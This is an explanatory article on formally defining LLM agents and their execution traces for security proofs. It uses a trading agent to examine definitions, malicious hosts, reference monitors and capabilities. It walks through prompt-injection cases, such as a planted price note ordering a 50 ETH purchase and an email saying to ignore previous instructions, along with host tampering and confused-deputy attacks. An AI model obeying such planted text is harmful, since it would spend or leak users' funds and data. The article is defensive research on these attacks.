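# Formal definitions of LLM agents and their execution traces in security

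## How an LLM agent runs and whom its user must trust

An LLM agent is a computer system that carries out tasks for a user by running a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text, and performing the operations specified in that text. People use agents to book travel, answer customer tickets, write software and manage money. Because an agent can spend money or send messages without anyone approving each step, security researchers want to prove, for example, that it never places an order outside its limits or that a given order came from it. Such proofs require exact definitions of the agent and of its execution trace, the step-by-step record of one run.

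### From text to action

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end. OpenAI's *Agents*, a documentation page for its agent-building toolkit (the Agents SDK), lists two common settings that developers can use to adjust the draw, temperature and top_p. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable, and a lower top_p excludes them. Because the draw is random, the same text can lead to different outputs, so an exact description of a model must give probabilities over outputs rather than one output per input.

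A model's output, such as "buy 1 ETH", has no effect unless other software acts on it. Developers therefore give the model descriptions of tools, which are named operations that other software performs, and a format for requesting them. A tool call is output in that format that gives a tool's name and its input. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes an execution layer that dispatches the call to a local function, a cloud service or some other backend. That layer belongs to the harness, an ordinary program that calls the model, extracts tool calls from its output, runs them and adds the results to the transcript. The transcript is the text the model reads at each step, and it contains the instructions, tool descriptions, earlier outputs and tool results.

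OpenAI's *Running agents* describes the resulting loop. The harness sends the transcript to the model. If the output contains tool calls, the harness runs them, appends the results and calls the model again. If the output is text of the expected type with no tool calls, the harness treats it as final and stops. The model can also hand the task to another agent, whose instructions then govern the next round, and a developer can cap the number of rounds. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows a coding agent through four rounds after a user asks it to fix failing tests. In the first round, the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads two files in the second, edits one of them and reruns the tests in the third, and writes a sentence reporting success in the fourth.

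Now take a trading agent with two tools. `price_feed` takes the name of a currency and returns its price. `place_order` takes an order and sends it to an exchange. The user's instruction is to buy 1 ETH (ether, the currency of the Ethereum network) if the price is below 2,100 dollars. On a day when the price is 2,050, a run might go like this:

1. The harness sends the model the instruction and the two tool descriptions. The output contains one tool call, `price_feed` with the input "ETH".
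2. The harness runs the call and adds "2050" to the transcript. The model's next output contains the call `place_order` with the input "buy 1 ETH".
3. The harness sends the order and adds the exchange's confirmation to the transcript. The model now produces a sentence telling the user about the purchase, with no tool call, and the loop ends.

Any comparison of 2,050 with 2,100 happens inside the model, not in the harness, and with some probability the same transcript leads to a different order or to none. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) built a larger agent of the same kind, VeriTrade, which fetches prices and market sentiment from two public services, uses the model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make decisions, and trades on a decentralised exchange.

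### What the industry definitions leave open

OpenAI's toolkit defines an agent as "a large language model (LLM) configured with instructions, tools, and optional runtime behavior". Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows by what controls the steps. Agents are "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", whereas in a workflow the programmer has fixed the path in code. The trading program would be a workflow by this standard if a programmer wrote the price comparison into the harness and used the model only to phrase the closing message. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that the term "agent" has no settled definition.

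These descriptions help people build things, but they are hard to use for proving a security property, first because they leave unclear where the agent ends. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment, and uses "harness" for the instructions and guardrails the model operates under. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) uses it for the software around the model, including the loop and the tools. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, uses it for the runtime infrastructure between the model's output and external action, and treats the environment (files, browsers, databases) as separate. A claim that "the harness is trustworthy" would therefore cover `place_order` under Anthropic's second usage but not its first.

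The general definition also leaves unclear which tools an agent "has". In Anthropic's toolkit, tools on the `allowed_tools` list are approved automatically, while unlisted tools remain available but require permission. So a call to an unlisted tool might be a violation or a routine request for approval, depending on settings that the definition does not mention. The agent's output also depends on settings. By default, OpenAI's harness passes tool results back to the model, but a different setting ends the run at the first tool call and returns the tool's result as the final answer. With that setting, the trading agent would answer "2050" even though the model never wrote that string.

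Neither company's definition specifies who runs the loop, or whether an agent remains the same after someone changes its model. Grigor and colleagues argue that such descriptions are not formal enough for security analysis, and propose defining an agent as a pair consisting of a model and a set of authorised tools.

### Two adversaries

The user of the trading agent depends on the company that serves the model, the operators of the price service and the exchange, whoever writes the text that the price service passes on, and the host (whoever controls the machine on which the harness runs). Attacks by outsiders who write text and attacks by the host require quite different defences, and it is easy to mistake protection against one for protection against the other.

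In prompt injection, an attacker plants text for the agent to read, which requires no access to the machine. Anthropic gives the example of an email containing instructions to ignore previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to the sender. A vulnerable model reading the inbox for its user might comply. The Frontier Model Forum attributes this weakness to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Suppose the trading agent's `price_feed` returns a short note about the currency along with the price, and outsiders can edit the note. ETH is at 2,300 dollars, so the agent should do nothing. An attacker replaces the note with an instruction for all trading agents to buy 50 ETH immediately. The note enters the same transcript as the user's instruction, and the model may well call `place_order` for 50 ETH.

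The host has far more power. Grigor and colleagues describe how a malicious host can replace the model, tamper with inputs, fabricate or suppress outputs, and disclose only the results it likes. The host doesn't have to break into anything to do this. OpenAI documents one setting that overrides the model for a whole run and another that lets the operator edit the model's input immediately before each call. The second setting has legitimate uses, such as trimming a long history or removing sensitive data, but a host could also use it to change a price from 2,300 to 1,900. A host can also bypass the model, send its own order and claim that the agent placed it. Grigor and colleagues cite cases in which developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

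A natural defence against planted text is a reference monitor, a component that checks every tool call and can block it. For the trading agent, the monitor could refuse any order above 1 ETH, and all orders while the latest price is 2,100 or more. It would then block the order for 50 ETH however persuasive the note was. Muruaga proposes a much more elaborate monitor, which checks each request against the task the user declared and what the agent has already done. To test it, he assumes that the model has already fallen for the attack and inserts the attacker's tool call directly after the first legitimate one. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, the monitor reduced the success rate of attempts to steal data from between 75 and 100 per cent to zero in all four domains. It did worse where the harmful action resembled the task, and 12.1 per cent of manipulation attempts still succeeded,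 down from 90.5 per cent. These results come from a single independent researcher testing his own design.

Muruaga assumes that the attacker cannot compromise the monitor. But a host that runs the monitor on its own machine can switch it off or feed it false data. Suppose the host changes the price from 2,300 to 1,900 before anything else reads it. The model requests 1 ETH, as instructed. The monitor allows the order because its size is permitted and the price appears low, and the user makes a purchase she told the agent not to make. Moving the monitor to the exchange would prevent the host from ordering 50 ETH, but the exchange still could not tell whether the model had requested an order or the host had made it up.

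To defend against the host, the scheme of Grigor and colleagues requires it to supply evidence for the steps behind an output. The evidence must show that the price service returned the recorded text and that the declared model produced the output from the recorded transcript. A host that changes 2,300 to 1,900 cannot produce this evidence. The scheme does not stop the planted note, however, because the price service did return the note and the declared model did request 50 ETH after reading it. The host can supply genuine evidence for both steps even though the user ends up with 50 ETH she never wanted.

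Protection against the host does not also protect against the malicious note, even though the host is the stronger attacker and could write the note into the transcript itself. In cryptography, protection against a stronger attacker normally covers weaker ones too, but here the two defences secure different properties. Evidence about the steps establishes where an order came from. An authentic order can still be harmful, so the monitor checks whether it falls within the user's limits.

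### What a security proof consists of

The trading example already contains the parts of a security proof. It needs a defined system, an adversary with stated powers, a property that should hold whatever that adversary does, and a list of assumptions. The two schemes fill these places differently:

| | Grigor and colleagues | Muruaga |
|---|---|---|
| System | An agent, the host that runs it, and a verifier that checks its outputs | A user, a chain of agents that delegate to one another, their tools, and a checkpoint outside the model |
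| Adversary | The host, with bounded computing power | Someone who can plant text and take over one agent or tool server |
| Property (one of several) | The verifier accepts no output that conflicts with the agent's declared configuration, except with negligible probability | The set of resources within an attacker's reach never grows when one agent delegates to the next |
| Assumptions | Secure hashes and signatures; model and tool services that behave as specified | An uncompromised checkpoint; unforgeable hashes and signatures; no attacks that cross from one session to another |

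Grigor and colleagues prove their result only under certain assumptions. It does not apply if the price service colludes with the host. It also sets no limit on delay, so a host can withhold an output indefinitely. The assumptions deserve as much attention as the theorem, because an attacker will target the assumption that is easiest to break.

Many cryptographic proofs work by contradiction. They show that an adversary who could violate a security property could also do something that cryptographers believe to be infeasible, usually breaking a hash function or forging a digital signature.

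A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. Some different inputs must share a hash, but for a secure hash function nobody knows a practical way to find them. Publishing the hash of the trading agent's instruction therefore commits the publisher to its exact wording, since changing 2,100 to 2,900 would change the hash. Grigor and colleagues identify an agent by the hash of a document that describes it.

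A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a private key. The holder signs the message with that key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. If the price service signed its replies, the host could not change 2,300 to 1,900, because the old signature would not match the new message and the host could not produce a new one. The signature would not guarantee that the price was correct. It also would not stop the host from presenting yesterday's signed price as today's, unless the message included a date and somebody checked it. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own scheme, where a host can replay old proofs.

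No key is safe against an attacker with unlimited time, who can try every possibility. Proofs therefore cover only polynomial-time adversaries. Such an adversary can use any strategy whose number of steps stays below some fixed polynomial in the security parameter $\lambda$, such as $\lambda^3$. This parameter can be thought of as the length of a key in bits. Trying all keys takes $2^\lambda$ steps, which outgrows every polynomial. For $\lambda = 128$, a machine testing a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. The adversary may also make random choices, so formal papers use the abbreviation PPT, for "probabilistic polynomial time".

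Such an adversary can still guess a key by luck, so proofs allow a negligible probability of failure. A probability $\varepsilon(\lambda)$ is negligible if, for every polynomial $p$, it drops below $1/p(\lambda)$ once $\lambda$ is large enough. For example, the chance of guessing a key in one try, $2^{-\lambda}$, is negligible. The quantity $1/\lambda^{10}$ is not negligible, even though it is smaller than one in a billion billion at $\lambda = 128$, because the definition concerns how fast the probability shrinks as $\lambda$ grows. An attacker who gets polynomially many attempts, each with a negligible chance of success, therefore still has only a negligible chance overall.

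A language model has no key that can be lengthened to make an attack less likely to succeed. If the planted note works in one run out of a thousand, an attacker who reaches a thousand runs can expect about one success. Better training and filters may lower the rate, but Anthropic writes that even its own layered safeguards together are not a guarantee. Muruaga therefore counts the model's output among the untrusted components and proves his theorems about the checkpoint.

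## An agent defined as a model and a set of authorised tools

Grigor and colleagues build up the pair of a model and a set of authorised tools in three short definitions (4.1 to 4.3), which they describe as minimal. In all three, $\Sigma^*$ is the set of finite strings of text.

A tool is a named function

$$\mathsf{tool}_t : \Sigma^* \to \Sigma^*$$

that takes one string and returns another. Its name $t$ comes from $\mathcal{V}_{\text{tool}}$, a fixed vocabulary of all recognised tools. Given "ETH", for example, `price_feed` might return "2050".

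The language model, which they call Core, is a probabilistic function

$$\mathsf{Core} : \Sigma^* \to \Sigma^* \times \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{V}_{\text{tool}} \times \Sigma^*).$$

The model takes a transcript $h$ and produces an output string $y$ and a set $C$ of requested tool calls. Each call is a pair $(t, x)$ of a tool name and an input string. $\mathcal{P}$ denotes the set of all subsets, so $C$ can contain no calls, one or several.

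An agent is then the pair $\mathcal{A} = (\mathsf{Core}, \mathcal{T})$, where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of authorised tools. For the trading agent, $\mathcal{T}$ contains `price_feed` and `place_order`.

### The loop

Grigor and colleagues describe how an agent runs in one sentence: at each step, Core processes the transcript, emits $y$ and invokes tools from $\mathcal{T}$, and the results go onto the end of the transcript. The same loop in pseudocode, with comments on the parts that remain informal:

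```
h ← starting transcript           # informal: what does it contain?
repeat
    (y, C) ← Core(h)
    for each (t, x) in C:
        r ← tool_t(x)
    h ← h with results appended   # informal: in what form and order?
until the run ends                # informal: when does it end?
```

An agent's behaviour depends heavily on its starting transcript, which Definition 4.3 leaves out. Under that definition, two trading agents with the same model and tools are the same agent, even if one is instructed to buy below 2,100 dollars and the other below 2,900. *AgentTrace* (2026), which describes a way to identify an agent's hidden model from its tool calls, avoids this by defining an agent as a model, system instructions, tools, and an orchestration mechanism that includes parsers and retry logic. Definition 4.1 also leaves out tool descriptions, giving each tool only a name and a behaviour. In *Think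 Twice Before You Act* (2026), a paper on attackers who tamper with those descriptions, the model's choice of action depends explicitly on the descriptions it can see.

In deployed systems, several parties write the starting transcript. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program on the user's computer supplies the tool list, the instructions, some facts about the machine and the user's message. OpenAI's server puts these in order and can add its own system message. The smallest fix is to include a fixed starting text in the agent's definition, with a gap for the user's request.

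The update rule is also incomplete because, read literally, it appends only the tools' results. If Core requests the prices of ETH and BTC in the same step, the transcript gains "2050" and "64000" with no indication of which price belongs to which currency. Codex appends both the call and its result, with the same identifier, `call_id`. An exact definition needs a rule like this.

Definition 4.3 does not state when a run ends. In OpenAI's toolkit, a run ends when the model produces output without tool calls. In Codex, Bolin explains, such output ends only one turn of a conversation, and if the user replies, the next turn starts from a prompt that contains the whole history. A definition therefore has to specify whether "one run" means a turn or a conversation. *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (2025), which concerns agents that install code repositories and build tools from them, specifies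 all of these points. Its agent starts from a given conversation history and environment state, appends each tool call and its result to the history, and terminates when the model outputs a final result instead of a call.

With similar conventions, the trading agent's run on a day when ETH costs 2,050 dollars looks like this:

| Step | What Core produces | What the tool returns | Transcript afterwards |
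|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | $h_0$: the instruction to buy 1 ETH if the price is below 2,100 dollars, and the descriptions of `price_feed` and `place_order` |
| 1 | $y$ is empty; $C$ = {(`price_feed`, "ETH")} | "2050" | $h_1$: all of $h_0$, then `price_feed("ETH")` with its result "2050" |
| 2 | $y$ is empty; $C$ = {(`place_order`, "buy 1 ETH")} | "bought 1 ETH at 2050" | $h_2$: all of $h_1$, then `place_order("buy 1 ETH")` with its result |
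| 3 | $y$ = "I bought 1 ETH at 2,050 dollars."; $C$ is empty | | $h_3$: all of $h_2$, then the closing sentence |

With some probability, Core requests 2 ETH in step 2 instead. That is equally a run of the same agent, because the definition does not specify which run is correct.

The gaps in the loop matter because the host runs the loop. Grigor and colleagues write that when an agent relies on remote services, the host code that builds prompts and connects tools is often an attacker's main target. Their pair of a model and a set of authorised tools omits that code, but the identity document that describes an agent to verifiers covers part of it by including hashes of the code that builds each request and parses each reply.

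The example also avoids several difficulties because the agent requests the price only once, uses only tools on the list, and never makes two calls in one step, and its transcript stays short.

### A price feed is not a function of its input

Suppose ETH costs 2,050 dollars at noon and 2,300 at one o'clock. If `price_feed` is a function from strings to strings, the input "ETH" must always give the same price. This causes trouble as soon as someone wants to check a call. Grigor and colleagues define the correct input-output pairs of a tool by the relation

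$$R_t = \{(x, r) \mid r = \mathsf{tool}_t(x)\}.$$

Definition 4.1 treats every tool as deterministic, so at most one of the pairs ("ETH", "2050") and ("ETH", "2300") can belong to this relation. A verifier who applied it literally would therefore reject an honest reply. The paper comes close to this problem in discussing a method where a committee repeats a computation and compares the answers. That method needs deterministic execution, which, according to the paper, is hard to reconcile with price feeds.

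One could make tools probabilistic, as Core is. This would allow both prices, but it would no longer record that the service returned only 2,050 at noon. Accepting every reply the service might ever give would be worse, because a host who changed 2,300 to 1,900 would pass the check if ETH could ever cost 1,900.

A better repair is to number the calls and write $r = \mathsf{tool}_t(x, k)$ for the reply to call number $k$. Since a service gives one reply to each call, the tool is a function again. The verifier now has to check that the service returned $r$ on call $k$. Grigor and colleagues already collect evidence of this form in their implementation, because their evidence certifies a single exchange with a named server.

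Evaluating a mathematical function twice is the same as evaluating it once, but calling `place_order` twice with "buy 1 ETH" buys 2 ETH. Call numbers distinguish the two orders but don't describe their effect on the user's account. Describing that effect requires an environment state that tool calls read and change, as in *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools*.

### Requests for tools outside the set

Suppose the exchange also offers a `withdraw` tool, which the developer has left out of $\mathcal{T}$. A planted note tells the agent to send all its funds to the attacker, and Core outputs a call to `withdraw`. Core's type permits this because a request can name any tool in the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}_{\text{tool}}$, not just those in $\mathcal{T}$. Under Definition 4.3, the agent invokes tools from $\mathcal{T}$, but the definition does not cover what happens to requests for tools outside $\mathcal{T}$.

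Changing Core's type so that every request must name a tool in $\mathcal{T}$ does not stop the model from generating the word "withdraw", because a type in a paper does not restrict a program that samples text. Another program still has to handle that output. *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* uses a type like this. Each agent has its own set of actions, which excludes running the tools it is building, and the model's output is either an action from that set or a final result.

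*Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) explains that the system around the model holds the credentials for its tools. The check therefore belongs in the harness. The repair is one extra line in the loop, which runs nothing and sets $r$ to a fixed error message if $t$ is not in $\mathcal{T}$. The definition should include this message because silently dropping the request would give Core a different transcript, and the model may then act differently.

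The set of tools can also change during a run. Codex can load tools from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol, a common format in which services describe their tools to models. Bolin notes that such a server can change its list of tools mid-conversation. A definition can handle this by giving $\mathcal{T}$ a step number, or by treating every change as the creation of a new agent. The scheme of Grigor and colleagues implies the latter, since it identifies an agent by a hash that covers its tools.

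### Sets of calls lose order and duplicates

Suppose the user asks for two separate purchases of 1 ETH, and the model requests both in the same step. The two requests are identical, and a set cannot contain the same element twice, so $C$ contains only one purchase. A set also doesn't record order, so $C$ is the same whether the model sells 1 BTC (bitcoin) before or after buying 1 ETH. If the account holds BTC but no cash, the purchase succeeds only if the sale comes first. Grigor and colleagues say their formalism is limited to sequential tool invocations, but Definition 4.2 does not represent a sequence.

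The repair is to replace the set with a finite list, which changes Core's type to

$$\mathsf{Core} : \Sigma^* \to \Sigma^* \times (\mathcal{V}_{\text{tool}} \times \Sigma^*)^*.$$

The final star means "finite sequences of". For an agent that only looks things up, the set usually does no harm.

A list fixes the order of the requests, but the replies can arrive in any order if the harness runs calls in parallel. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) handles this by recording calls and returns as separate events in one sequence. In its formal definition, a return event contains the tool's name and the result. If two `place_order` calls are open at once, the name does not show which confirmation belongs to which order, whereas an identifier like Codex's `call_id` would.

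The harness can also create duplicates that the model never requested. Suppose the exchange executes an order for 1 ETH but its confirmation gets lost. A harness that automatically retries will buy 2 ETH, and one that does not will buy 1, even with the same Core, tools and single request. This is a good reason for *AgentTrace* to count retry logic as part of the agent. Definition 4.3 can stay a pair if the loop forbids hidden retries, so that every attempt is a separate call with its own number and the failed attempt appears in the transcript.

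### Transcripts that get shorter

In the loop above, each transcript begins with the entire previous one. Bolin writes that Codex normally preserves this property so that the model's provider can reuse computation from the previous request. Core's type accepts strings of any length, but every real model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for its input and output together. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill this window, so Codex cannot preserve the property indefinitely.

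When a conversation in Codex exceeds a set number of tokens, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Anthropic's *Compaction* documents a similar feature with a default threshold of 150,000 tokens. The model writes a summary, and on later requests the service drops everything before it. The UK AI Security Institute's documentation page *Compaction* also lists removing tool results and reasoning from the history, or cutting the history to a given percentage of its length.

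Grigor and colleagues also recommend summarising the transcript periodically, because their preferred evidence for a model call takes longer to produce as the transcript grows. But an agent that does this no longer fits Definition 4.3, which only allows text to be added to the transcript.

The difference matters for security because a summary can change what the agent does. Suppose the trading agent checks the price every minute for weeks, and the model then summarises its instruction as "buy 1 ETH when the price is low". With ETH at 2,300 dollars, it may now buy. Everything the model outputs after the summary is genuine, given the transcript it read. A verifier who checked only those later steps would find nothing wrong, whether the model wrote the bad summary by mistake or the host wrote it deliberately.

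How to repair the definition depends on who does the shortening. If a fixed program does it, for example by deleting the oldest tool results, the agent's definition can include an update rule $U$ that computes the next transcript:

$$h_{j+1} = U(h_j, y_j, \text{calls}_j, \text{results}_j).$$

*Think Twice Before You Act* uses a general rule $U$ to compute the agent's next memory from its current memory, its action and the tool's reply. If $U$ is deterministic, a verifier can recompute the next memory from the same inputs.

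A verifier cannot recompute a summary written by a model, because sampling again would produce different words, so the summary has to count as a step of the run. Core takes the old transcript and an instruction to summarise it as input, and its output becomes the basis of the next transcript. This step needs the same evidence as any other. The agent's definition should also include the summarising instruction, since Anthropic lets developers replace the default entirely.

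Codex's current method makes checking even harder, because OpenAI's service returns the shortened conversation as a list that includes an encrypted item. Bolin describes this item as preserving the model's "latent understanding" of what came before. The item is a string, so it fits the type of a transcript, but a user who reads the transcript cannot tell whether it still includes her limit of 2,100 dollars.

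### What "authorised" can mean

Grigor and colleagues do not define "authorised" separately. Their scheme needs $\mathcal{T}$ to tell agents apart. An agent with `withdraw` is different from one without it, and nobody should be able to pass off the outputs of one as those of the other. A list of tool names is enough for that, but not for settling whether an agent had permission to sell a particular customer's ETH.

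Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial on access control, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines authorising as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is the entity that receives such grants and is the unit of accountability. By this standard, $\mathcal{T}$ is only part of an authorisation, because it lists tools without identifying who granted their use or whose account they may access.

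The harness could limit tool inputs as well as tool names. For example, it could apply a rule $\mathsf{allow}(t, x)$ that accepts `place_order` only for 1 ETH or less. Since $x$ is a string, the rule must parse it exactly as the exchange does, so that "buy 1 ETH" and "buy 1000000000000000000 wei" (the same amount in the currency's smallest unit) count as equal. Fifty orders for 1 ETH each would still pass, because the rule checks each call separately. To cap the total, the rule must also take the run's history as an input.

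Even a rule that uses the history can fail to check whose authority the agent is using. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of a Tymshare compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write in a directory named SYSX, so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. When a user gave that name as the destination for debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX.

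The compiler had authority from Tymshare for writing statistics and from the user for writing debugging output, but no way to specify which one it was using to write a given file. Hardy argues that checking file names would not have solved this. The compiler could not refuse to write debugging output to the whole SYSX directory, because someone with legitimate access might want it there. Refusing only (SYSX)BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed. The system's developers added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

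An agent that fits Definition 4.3 can make the same mistake. Suppose a company runs one trading agent for all its customers, and the harness logs in to the exchange with a credential that covers every account. Alice asks the agent to sell 1 ETH from account 7, which belongs to Bob. Core requests `place_order` with the input "sell 1 ETH from account 7". The tool is in $\mathcal{T}$, the amount is within the limit, and the exchange accepts the company's credential. Bob loses his ETH even though nobody has planted any text or tampered with the host. Core's requests contain only a tool name and a string, with no field for the authority behind them.

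Hardy's solution is to use capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that prove their holder's right to access a particular object. At Tymshare, the compiler would have held one capability for the statistics file, and each user would have supplied another for the debugging output. Each capability would have identified a file and permitted writing to it. A user who knew the name (SYSX)BILL but had no capability for that file could not have directed the debugging output to it.

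In the trading agent, Alice's session starts with a capability for her account, and `place_order` requires a capability, so she can't trade on Bob's account just by giving its number. But everything Core reads and writes is text, which can leak. If the capability itself were in the transcript, an attacker could plant a note telling the model to copy it into an email. The harness should therefore keep the capabilities in a table and let Core refer to them by number. The smallest change to the definition is to add a third component to each request, making it $(t, x, i)$, where $i$ is the number of an entry in this user's table. If the table has no such entry, the harness refuses the call.

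Muruaga prevents Alice's sale differently. In his scheme, authority passes from a user along a chain of agents. Each agent may access only resources that the previous party could access and that its own role allows, and infrastructure outside the language model computes this set at each link. Account 7 is not among Alice's resources, so the agent cannot access it while working for her, although it can while working for Bob. This is a form of access control in which permissions depend on the user as well as the agent. Computer scientists have long disagreed about whether checking permissions and handing out capabilities are equivalent. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, prove that the two are fundamentally different, and give what they describe as the first formal characterisation of freedom from confused deputy attacks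 for programs.

Capabilities work less well for a language model than for a compiler. Tymshare's programmers could have written code that always used one capability for statistics and the other for debugging output. A model chooses the number $i$ by generating text, and a planted note can influence its choice. A customer service agent with capabilities for a customer's account and the company's refund account might therefore pay from the wrong one. The table limits the damage because, with an honest harness, planted text cannot give the agent access to an account that is not in the table. But the table does not prevent harmful combinations of permitted actions. In Muruaga's example, an agent that may read confidential documents and send external email can leak the documents without exceeding either permission.

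### A tool that can run any program

Codex comes with a tool named `shell`, which runs commands on the user's computer. These commands can read or delete files, install programs and send data to websites. Suppose the trading agent has `shell` instead of `place_order`, and runs on a machine that has internet access and stores the exchange credentials. A short command can still place an order, and another can withdraw the funds, even though $\mathcal{T}$ contains no tool for either.

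More generally, suppose the shell can run a program $p$ that does the same thing as some tool $t$. Calling `shell` with the command "$p$ $x$" then has the same effect as calling $t$ with input $x$, so removing $t$ from $\mathcal{T}$ doesn't limit what the agent can do. An agent whose only tool is `shell` can do as much as one that also has twenty such file and network tools. The list of names is informative only about tools that the shell cannot replace, such as an exchange account whose credentials are on another machine.

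Limiting the input does not help much, because the input is itself a program. A rule that blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, will miss a script that deletes them another way. Hardy found a similar problem with checking file names, but a shell command can also assemble a forbidden name while it runs.

An effective restriction has to limit what the command can reach while it is running. Codex runs its shell tool in a sandbox, which controls which folders a command can write to and whether it can use the network. Bolin points out that the sandbox covers only this tool, and that tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits. Codex also describes the sandbox to the model in the starting transcript, but this description does not restrain the model. Muruaga argues more generally that safety rules in prompts are no substitute for a check outside the model, because the model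 can ignore them.

Listing the tool together with its confinement repairs the definition. The entry for `shell` becomes a pair (`shell`, $s$), where $s$ specifies the folders that commands can read and write, the network addresses they can contact and the credentials they can use. Since Codex allows the sandbox settings to change during a conversation, $s$ also needs a step number. For an agent with a shell, almost all the security information in $\mathcal{T}$ is in $s$, because a shell with all the user's own rights is close to the largest permission she could give, while one with a single writable folder, no network access and no credentials is a modest permission.

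## Formal models that add memory, environment and permissions

Call numbers, capability tables and sandbox settings each fill one gap in the pair. Other researchers start with more components, which lets them state security questions that the pair cannot express. However, someone must supply a value for each added component before any property that depends on it can be checked.

### States, observations and rules

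Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a language for safety rules that a program enforces while an agent runs. They define an agent as a tuple $(S, A, \Omega, \Pi, \Delta)$:

- $S$ is the set of states the agent can be in, $A$ the set of actions it can take, and $\Omega$ the set of observations it can receive.
- $\Pi : \Omega \to S$ is the perception function, which turns the current observation into a state.
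- $\Delta : U \times S \to A$ is the policy, which chooses an action given a state and a user instruction from the set $U$.

In state $s_i$ with instruction $u$, the agent takes the action $a_i = \Delta(u, s_i)$, receives an observation $\omega_i$ and moves to the state $s_{i+1} = \Pi(\omega_i)$. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions.

In their example, a user asks an agent to transfer 100 dollars to Bob. Bob is her son, but she may later have a colleague or friend with the same name. A rule therefore checks before each transfer whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, requires her confirmation. In general, the rules evaluate a planned action using the trajectory so far. The pair cannot express such a check because a tool call consists of a name and a string, and "100 dollars to Bob" is the same string for either Bob.

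To use the rule, someone has to write the family check, keep the list of relatives current and find a way to tell the two Bobs apart. Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 write rules. Its rules for household robots had a precision of 95.56 per cent and a recall of 70.96 per cent, so nearly everything they flagged was hazardous, but they missed about 29 per cent of the hazards.

The tuple captures less than the pair in one respect. Suppose the trading agent sees a price of 2,050 dollars, buys 1 ETH and then checks the price again. If the price is still 2,050, $\Pi$ returns the same state as before, and $\Delta$, which is deterministic, chooses the same action. The agent keeps buying for as long as the price stays the same. Core would at least have the first purchase in its transcript. The rules avoid this problem because they can refer to the whole trajectory. The agent's definition needs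 a perception function that also reads the previous state, and a policy that gives probabilities. *Think Twice Before You Act* has both. Its agent is a four-tuple of environment, memory, tools and a planner that samples actions, and its update rule $U$ reads the current memory.

### The same action in two contexts

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, separate what the model reads from the state of the world. At step $t$, the language model $f$ samples an action:

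$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t).$$

Here $p$ is the user's prompt, $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ is the sequence of earlier actions and observations, and $M_t$ is memory that persists across tasks, such as system prompts, user preferences and summaries of old conversations. The action then changes the environment and produces an observation:

$$(E_t, \mathrm{obs}_t) = \mathsf{Step}(E_{t-1}, a_t).$$

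$\mathsf{Step}$ is non-deterministic, so the same action in the same state can have several outcomes. For the trading agent, $E_t$ would contain the market price and the user's balance. This lets the model describe changing prices and repeated orders, which plain functions on strings could not.

To judge an action, Siu and colleagues use the execution context

$$\mathcal{C}_t = (p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t, E_t, S_{\mathrm{auth},t}, G).$$

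The last two components concern sources, which are the users, tools, files, websites and other entities that produce information. $S_{\mathrm{auth},t}$ is the set of sources authenticated at step $t$. $G$ is a permission graph whose arrows show which sources may access or influence which others. For example, an arrow leads from user A to user A's calendar, but not to user B's. The agent is also a source and has its own arrows.

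Their central example is the action "delete file with ID '13'". Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out her old files, and it deletes file 13. In another run, she asks for a summary of a web page, and text planted in the page makes the agent delete the same file. The agent, the tool and the input string are identical in both runs, so a filter on file deletion would either block the clean-up or allow the attack. The execution contexts differ in the user's objective and the source of the instruction.

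A careful reader could tell these two runs apart from the transcript, which contains both the request and the web page. But the text cannot establish who typed the request. If the file's owner and a stranger type the same sentence, Core may receive exactly the same transcript, and only the authenticated sources and the permission graph show that the stranger had no right to delete the file. The graph also precisely describes how Alice's agent sold Bob's ETH. It has an arrow from the agent to account 7 but none from Alice to account 7, which is how Siu and colleagues define a confused deputy.

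This definition needs two changes before it can be used to build a checker. By the transition rule, $E_t$ is the environment after action $a_t$, so a check meant to stop the action has to use $E_{t-1}$. The arrows also need to be labelled with operations, because an unlabelled arrow doesn't distinguish permission to view an account from permission to sell from it.

The larger difficulty is obtaining the values. An operator can get the authenticated sources from a login system and much of the graph from existing access controls. But Siu and colleagues define four security properties on the context that also depend on which input caused an action and whether the action serves the user's objective. They assign these judgements to idealised oracle functions, which they acknowledge real systems can only approximate.

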